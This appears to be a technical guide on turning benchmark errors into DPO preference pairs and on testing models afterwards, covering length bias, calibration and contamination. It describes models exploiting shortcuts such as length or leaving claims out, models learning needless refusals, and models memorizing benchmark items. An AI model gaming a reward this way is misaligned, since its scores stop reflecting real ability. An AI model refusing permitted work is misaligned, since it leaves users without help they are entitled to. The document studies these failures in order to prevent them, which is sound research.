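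For free text, a common safeguard is to limit the difference in length between the two answers. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese language models. The developers sampled four answers to each prompt, had a judge model score them, and paired the best with the worst. They dropped every pair in which one answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. They also told the judge not to penalize differences in the length of the reasoning.

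A limit on the length ratio controls the size of the difference but not its direction. If the chosen answer were 20% longer in every pair, all the pairs would pass and length would still predict the chosen answer perfectly. Developers therefore also need the chosen answer to be longer about as often as it is shorter. If it is shorter in 700 of 1,000 pairs, dropping 400 of those would balance the set but discard many confirmed errors. Developers can keep more of them by sampling several correct answers to each question and choosing the one closest in length to the failed output.

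Other remedies change the training objective. SimPO, described in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested a length penalty on the reward and an extra length term in the DPO loss, and found that they shortened answers only to a limited extent. Corrections can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some leading reward models penalize long answers. It tests for this with mathematical answers because short and long ones can be equally correct, which makes a preference for a wrong answer of a different length easy to see.

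### Saying less

A summary with few claims has few chances to be wrong. If a developer picks the summary with the smaller share of errors as the chosen answer, training can reward leaving things out. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents VERI-DPO, a method designed to prevent this in summaries of hospital stays.

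Their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes eight summaries from the same patient records. The method splits each one into claims, and a second model labels every claim as supported by the records, contradicted by them, or neither. Each summary then gets a score:

$$U = n_s - 3n_c - 0.5n_u + 0.25\min(n, 12) - 2d - 2m$$

Here *n*ₛ, *n*꜀ and *n*ᵤ are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unsettled claims, and *n* is their total. The fourth term rewards coverage up to 12 claims, and the last two penalize repeated claims (*d*) and phrases about the summary itself (*m*).

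Suppose one summary makes six claims, all supported, and another makes twelve, of which eleven are supported and one is contradicted. If the last three terms are dropped and the score is divided by the number of claims, the short summary scores higher, 1.0 to 0.67. With the full score, the long summary scores higher, 11 to 7.5.

Liu and colleagues also require the two summaries to differ by at least two points in score and by no more than six in number of claims. The chosen summary may have at most two claims marked as contradicted, and the rejected one must have at least one that the checker marked with high confidence. The two summaries in the example would not form a pair, because the lower-scoring one contains no error. Even among the high-confidence marks, only about 29% were right on development data. The method depends on large differences between whole summaries, and rejected summaries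 averaged 4.8 marked claims while chosen ones averaged 0.5.

To test the controls, they trained on pairs chosen without the coverage and repetition terms or the limit on the number of claims, and on random pairs. GPT-4o, which had no part in choosing the pairs, judged the results. Each row averages three training runs:

| Pairs | Claims in chosen minus rejected summary | Contradicted claims after training | Supported claims per summary | Repetition |
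|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.1 | 10.2% | 11.6 | 0.084 |
| Without the controls | −1.6 | 8.6% | 12.4 | 0.090 |
| With the controls | +0.1 | 7.4% | 13.1 | 0.018 |

In the main evaluation, the untrained model had 11.6% contradicted claims and 12.0 supported claims per summary. Even without the controls, the trained model made at least as many supported claims as the untrained one. The shortcut seems to have made training less helpful, but not harmful. Repetition was almost as high after training on random pairs, so a preference for short summaries can't be its main cause.

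Two researchers compared summaries from the main VERI-DPO model and the untrained model without knowing which model had written each. They preferred VERI-DPO for preserving important information in 47 of 100 judgments and the untrained model in 20. On 1,000 patients from a newer set of records, the number of claims per summary was almost unchanged, but the improvement was also much smaller, with the share of contradicted claims, as measured with GPT-4o, falling from 11.2% to 10.2%.

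### Confidence

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 80%. Training on pairs can leave a model overconfident, because the DPO loss doesn't train it to give probabilities that match how often its answers are right.

Suppose a model can't tell a group of yes-or-no questions apart, and "yes" is correct for 70% of them. SFT has its lowest loss when the model gives "yes" a probability of 70%. DPO has its lowest loss at a margin of about 0.85. At β = 0.05, the two log-ratios then differ by about 17, which multiplies the odds of "yes" against "no" by more than 20 million. Training would normally stop long before that, but it pushes the model towards near-certainty on questions where a probability of 70% would be right.

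*Know When You're Wrong* compared the two methods at this value of β. The study trained Qwen3-4B on seven tasks, including yes-or-no questions, word problems and trivia. For the open-ended tasks, confidence was the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether its own answer was correct. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Separation is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would be guessing:

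| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Calibration error fell after DPO because accuracy rose while the model remained overconfident. Separation got worse, most of all on the word problems, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The study's conclusion that DPO degrades calibration is therefore broader than its figures support. The model was already overconfident, probably from the reinforcement learning in its original training. SFT largely removed that overconfidence, but DPO didn't.

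This is weak evidence about pairs built from benchmark errors, because the rejected answers were random wrong labels or empty strings. Training with an empty string as the rejected answer teaches a model only to prefer any answer to none. Using the model's own confident mistakes might have had a different effect, since training would lower the probability of those specific answers.

Poor calibration matters when a system uses confidence to decide what to do next, such as whether to look up a fact. The original model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so raising the lookup threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of trivia questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%. After SFT, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%, so a developer could choose how cautious the system should be. The study recommends finishing with a short round of SFT on the model's own correct answers.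 This worked after reinforcement learning, and it is worth trying after DPO.

### Needless refusal

If every chosen answer admits that the model can't help, the model may learn to refuse regardless of the request. Yin and colleagues guard against this with two-sided pairs, where the rejected answers include needless refusals as well as invented tool calls. Reverse pairs similarly guard against overcorrecting boundary failures.

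Two-sided pairs work best when the two sides look alike. For example, the question about the time in Park Forest Village could appear once with a clock tool and once without. Both pairs would contain the same two answers, a call to the clock and a statement that no clock is available. As with the two versions of the alphabet question, each answer is chosen in one pair and rejected in the other, so the model has to check which tools it has. If the questions with missing tools were all about the time and the others were all about the weather, the model could learn to refuse questions about the time.

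Yin and colleagues' model still lost some of its ability as it became more reliable. The reinforcement learning that taught it to use tools had raised the rate at which it invented tools when none were available from 34.8% to 90.2%, and its reward on ordinary tool tasks from 0.22 to 0.45. DPO reversed about 62% of the increase in invented tools and about half of the increase in reward. It also lowered the failure rate from 100% to 71.4% when the model had a tool that didn't suit the question, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

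Yin and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental, but one DPO run on one model can't establish that. The lower reward may come from needless refusals, which a different mix of pairs could reduce, or from worse tool calls, which a different mix might not improve. Counting refusals on tasks where the right tool is available would help distinguish these causes.

### Predicting the chosen answer without reading it

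All of these shortcuts except overconfidence leave traces in the pairs, so developers can look for them before training. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only features of style and found that it could often tell chosen answers from rejected ones. A similar check for benchmark pairs takes four steps:

1. Record simple features of both answers, such as the number of tokens, list items and headings, the final label, and whether the answer refuses. Leave out the wording and anything else that would let the classifier judge correctness.
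2. Calculate how well each feature predicts the chosen answer by itself, separately for each subject and type of question.
3. Train a small classifier on all the features together, because a combination can give away what no single feature does. Keep all pairs from the same question on one side of the split between training and test data.
4. Test it on pairs it hasn't seen. With 400 test pairs, an accuracy between 45% and 55% is consistent with guessing.

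High accuracy shows that a shortcut exists, but not that DPO will learn it. Some features predict the chosen answer for reasons related to correctness. An output that breaks off before the final answer is both short and wrong, and in the tool pairs a refusal should predict the chosen answer perfectly once the classifier's input shows that the tool is missing. Reading a few dozen of the pairs that the classifier gets right with the highest confidence will usually show which kind of feature it has found. If the feature is unrelated to correctness, developers can choose a different correct answer, add pairs in which the feature predicts the rejected answer, or drop some of the pairs that share it.

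## Testing a model after training on benchmark errors

Suppose a model answers 850 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly, and a developer turns the 150 failures into preference pairs. If the model memorized the 150 chosen answers and learned nothing else, it could still score 100%. Its score on the other 850 questions can fall but not rise, because it already answered them correctly. Any improvement must therefore come from questions whose answers the model saw in training, so the benchmark no longer measures general ability.

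Testing a model only on questions it previously failed gives a misleading result, even if the model never trains on them. If a model gets each of 100 questions right half the time, it will fail about 50 on the first attempt and answer about 25 of those correctly on the second, with no training in between. It will also get about 25 of the other 50 wrong on the second attempt, but a test made only of failures leaves those out.

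Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict what short programs in the language Lua would print. The exam was 889 programs that the model had failed in all four attempts, none of which were used for training. After the first of three rounds of training, the number of correct answers rose from 12 to between 92 and 131 in four separate runs. But on a new exam of 2,340 programs, not selected for the model's failures, average accuracy rose only from 8.3% to 8.7%. The starting model had only 12 correct answers to lose on the old exam, so nearly every changed result counted as a gain. The later rounds raised accuracy on the new exam to 16.7%.

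### What a higher score shows

The meaning of a higher score depends on where the training questions came from:

| Training questions | What a higher score on the test shows |
|---|---|
| The test questions themselves | The model can recall the answers |
| Paraphrases of the test questions | The model can recall the answers when the wording changes |
| The same benchmark's training split | The model has become better at this benchmark, including its format and labeling habits |
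| New questions that match the kinds of error | The model has become better at the skill, if the new questions aren't close copies of test questions |

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compares the first three cases, using results from Llama-2 models that other researchers had fine-tuned. Xiao and Cheng measured how much better each model did on the original test questions than on paraphrases, then subtracted the same gap for the starting model. Training on the test questions raised the gap by an average of 18.7 percentage points. Training on the training split lowered it by 1.2 points, although only two models had been trained this way.

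This check missed training on paraphrases, giving a result of −9.1 points. Comparing scores on the paraphrases with scores on newly written questions detected it, with a gap of 33.4 points. Training on paraphrases can raise scores greatly. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), models trained on paraphrased test questions matched GPT-4 on three benchmarks.

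A gain from training on part of a benchmark is real learning, but it may not extend beyond that benchmark. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark's questions and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half. On the Python problems in MBPP, it rose by 17 points on the half used for training and 9 on the other. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve. The evidence is weaker for MuSR, because the model scored close to chance on the related benchmark, which may have been too hard to show a gain.

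New questions have to differ enough from the test questions. For the model that took $20 off a $60 order instead of 20%, a question about 30 pencils with 20% off is almost a paraphrase. A question about adding a 15% tip to a restaurant bill requires the same skill in a new setting. High scores can fail to carry over even to slightly changed tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that after small changes to 89 coding tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes could also have made the tasks harder, which may explain some of the drop.

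### Learning the reference's mistakes

A model trained towards reference answers also learns their mistakes, and its score rises if the test contains the same mistakes. For example, the reference answer to the Arabic question about copying out the alphabet is 130, which is wrong, so a model that learns to give that answer scores higher.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited a benchmark of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, such as letters, memos and invoices. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every label. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, yet the best published accuracy on the benchmark is 98.8%.

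The test split has 40,000 pages, of which 4,317 have a faulty label. If a model has 98.8% accuracy, its answer differs from the label on only 480 pages. Even if all 480 of those labels were faulty, the model would have reproduced the other 3,837, or 89% of the faulty labels. Some of the pages with faulty labels fit no category or more than one, so they have no single right answer. But 1,166 of them clearly belong in a different category, and the model must have repeated the wrong label on at least 686 of those (59%).

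A model can reproduce a benchmark's wrong labels without seeing the test pages, because the mistakes follow patterns. For example, 84% of the relabeled "letters" are memos, so a model can learn from the training split to call such memos letters. After training on the original labels, the document model LayoutLMv3 gave the wrong original label for 75.8% of the 1,166 relabeled pages and the corrected label for 15.7%.

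Most of the harm from training on wrong labels did not show up on the benchmark's own test split. Retraining LayoutLMv3 on corrected labels raised its accuracy from 94.6% to 97.5% on the corrected test pages, and from 83.7% to 97.2% on 1,002 documents from other sources. The larger gain came mainly from no longer misclassifying handwritten pages. Both versions of the model are classifiers, not chat models trained with DPO, but a preference pair with a wrong reference as its chosen answer teaches the same kind of mistake.

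### Finding wrong references from many models' answers

Few developers can spend two years checking labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong references in the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, describes how the chance of matching the reference depends on ability:

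$$P(\text{match}) = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The chance of a match is close to *c* for very weak models and close to *d* for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each question twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0. If the curve with *d* = 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the reference, which suggests that the reference is wrong. In one such case, about business etiquette in Japan, the response marked as better claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

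Of the 874 questions the method flagged, 81% were mislabeled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the questions it didn't flag. GPT-5.4 made these judgments after reading the opinions of several strong models, so the check isn't independent of the method, which also relies on strong models' answers. A simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the reference answer, did almost as well, at 78.6% for the same number of questions. Neither method can distinguish a wrong reference answer from a question that misleads strong models, so a person still needs to review the flagged questions.

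### What agreement with a wrong reference means

One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the references that Land and Bikel's method had flagged in the preference benchmarks, while its peers agreed with 38%. Just as teachers suspect copying when two students make the same unusual mistakes, agreement with wrong references is stronger evidence of contamination than agreement with correct ones, which any capable model would reach.

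Land and Bikel offer two explanations. The model's training data included 40 million preference pairs from public sources, which may have contained benchmark questions. Or its developers may have over-optimized for the benchmarks by choosing training data and model versions that led to high scores. The training data aren't public, so nobody outside the company can check.

A model can also reproduce a benchmark's labeling patterns without having seen its questions. In some faulty pairs from RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the response marked as better is short and the other is detailed. A reward model that scores short answers higher would match those labels. LayoutLMv3 reproduced three-quarters of the wrong labels on its test pages after training only on the training split, although about half of those pages had a near-duplicate in that split.

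One-off mistakes are therefore better evidence of contamination than mistakes that follow a rule. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, when given one problem from HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, solved it and then wrote out the next four from memory, including the misspelling "examble". The model reproduced 96% of the benchmark's problems along with their reference solutions. Developers should run a similar check on the starting model, because its score may already be inflated before training.

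Developers can keep a list of reference answers known to be wrong and measure how often the model agrees with them before and after training. If agreement rises, the model is probably learning the benchmark's mistakes.

### Splitting the questions before making pairs

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, studied where people prefer to see an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. They collected 72 human judgments for each of 258 conversations, with six questions about each of six pairs of positions, both with and without a "sponsored" label. Before training with DPO, they assigned each whole conversation to the training set or the test set. Splitting the judgments at random would have put judgments from practically every test conversation in the training set too. On the held-out conversations, DPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy at predicting the judgments from 40.3% to 50.5% for labeled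 advertisements and from 36.5% to 55.8% for unlabeled ones.

Developers should also split benchmark errors by question. One question can produce many pairs, including step-level and reversed pairs, and all of them should go in the same set, either training or test. Developers should make the split before they grade any outputs, so that the test set is a fair sample of the benchmark and not just the questions the model got wrong.

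Different questions can still be near copies of one another. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages had a near-duplicate in the training split, such as another filled-in copy of the same form. Without those pages in the test, models trained on corrected labels scored 0.9 to 3.1 points lower. Image models that had never trained on the benchmark scored about the same with or without those pages, so the remaining pages weren't simply harder.

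Matching words is not enough to find near-duplicate text. Spiesberger and colleagues collected training examples that posed the same problem as a test question in different words, and no standard filter removed more than 6.5% of them. They found the examples by searching for texts with similar meaning and asking a judge model whether each match was equivalent. The same method is practical for a few thousand preference pairs.

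Someone should also check the test set's references, including those the model agrees with, since reviewing only disagreements can inflate the score.

### Reusing a test set

Even a clean test set becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 70%. If their mistakes are independent, the highest score on a 500-question test will average about 74%. Versions of the same model share many mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but the highest score still overstates accuracy on average.

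Schröder used the exam of 889 programs in four series of experiments, and the results of each series influenced the design of the next. This was one reason for testing the final models on a new exam. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, is designed for reuse. It has 498 published questions for development, 500 hidden ones for testing, and 672 in reserve in case the hidden ones leak. A model that does much better on the published questions than on the hidden ones has probably trained on them.

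### Fresh questions and other benchmarks

The best-known fresh test set is GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). It contains 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. To check that the two sets matched, the researchers showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little difference.

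Later evidence on whether contamination distorts comparisons between models is mixed. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models from the Llama 3 era and earlier, first on original questions and then on paraphrases. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared four newer base models and counted every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base lost 16.6 points and fell from first to last. That penalty is too large, since the model could probably have solved some of those questions without having seen them.

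Xiao and Cheng's reassuring result depends on contamination being similar across models. When developers compare a model before and after training on benchmark errors, only the later version has trained on the pairs, so the comparison is fair only if the test questions are new.

A lower score on reworded questions doesn't prove memorization. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording can change results in both directions. Developers should therefore also test the starting model on the original and reworded questions, then compare its change in score with the fine-tuned model's.

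A different benchmark is a stronger test, as in the work on Q-Reflector, which trained and tested on separate benchmarks. Ideally, the test benchmark requires the same skill but has different authors, format and grader. It should also be neither too easy nor too hard for the starting model, so that its score can visibly rise or fall.

### Counting losses as well as gains

An overall score doesn't show how many answers changed. In one of Schröder's runs, the last round of training fixed 67 answers on the original exam and broke 36, a net gain of 31. If training had made no difference, fixes and breaks would be equally likely, and the chance of 67 or more fixes among 103 changes would be about 0.15%. Ai and colleagues used a similar comparison, McNemar's test.

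This calculation treats every question as independent, but the 889 programs came from only 25 templates. The last round's gain was clear in all four runs when each program counted separately, but in only one or two of them, depending on the test, when Schröder accounted for the shared templates.

Some of the errors a model newly makes after training are due to chance. In the last round, the four models got wrong between 14% and 30% of the questions their predecessors had got right. When Schröder trained on the same data again with a different random seed, dozens of answers also changed in each direction, while average accuracy stayed about the same. A second training run therefore helps show which new errors come from the pairs. If the same questions go wrong in both runs, and many of the new answers are needless refusals, the pairs have probably taught the model to refuse too often.
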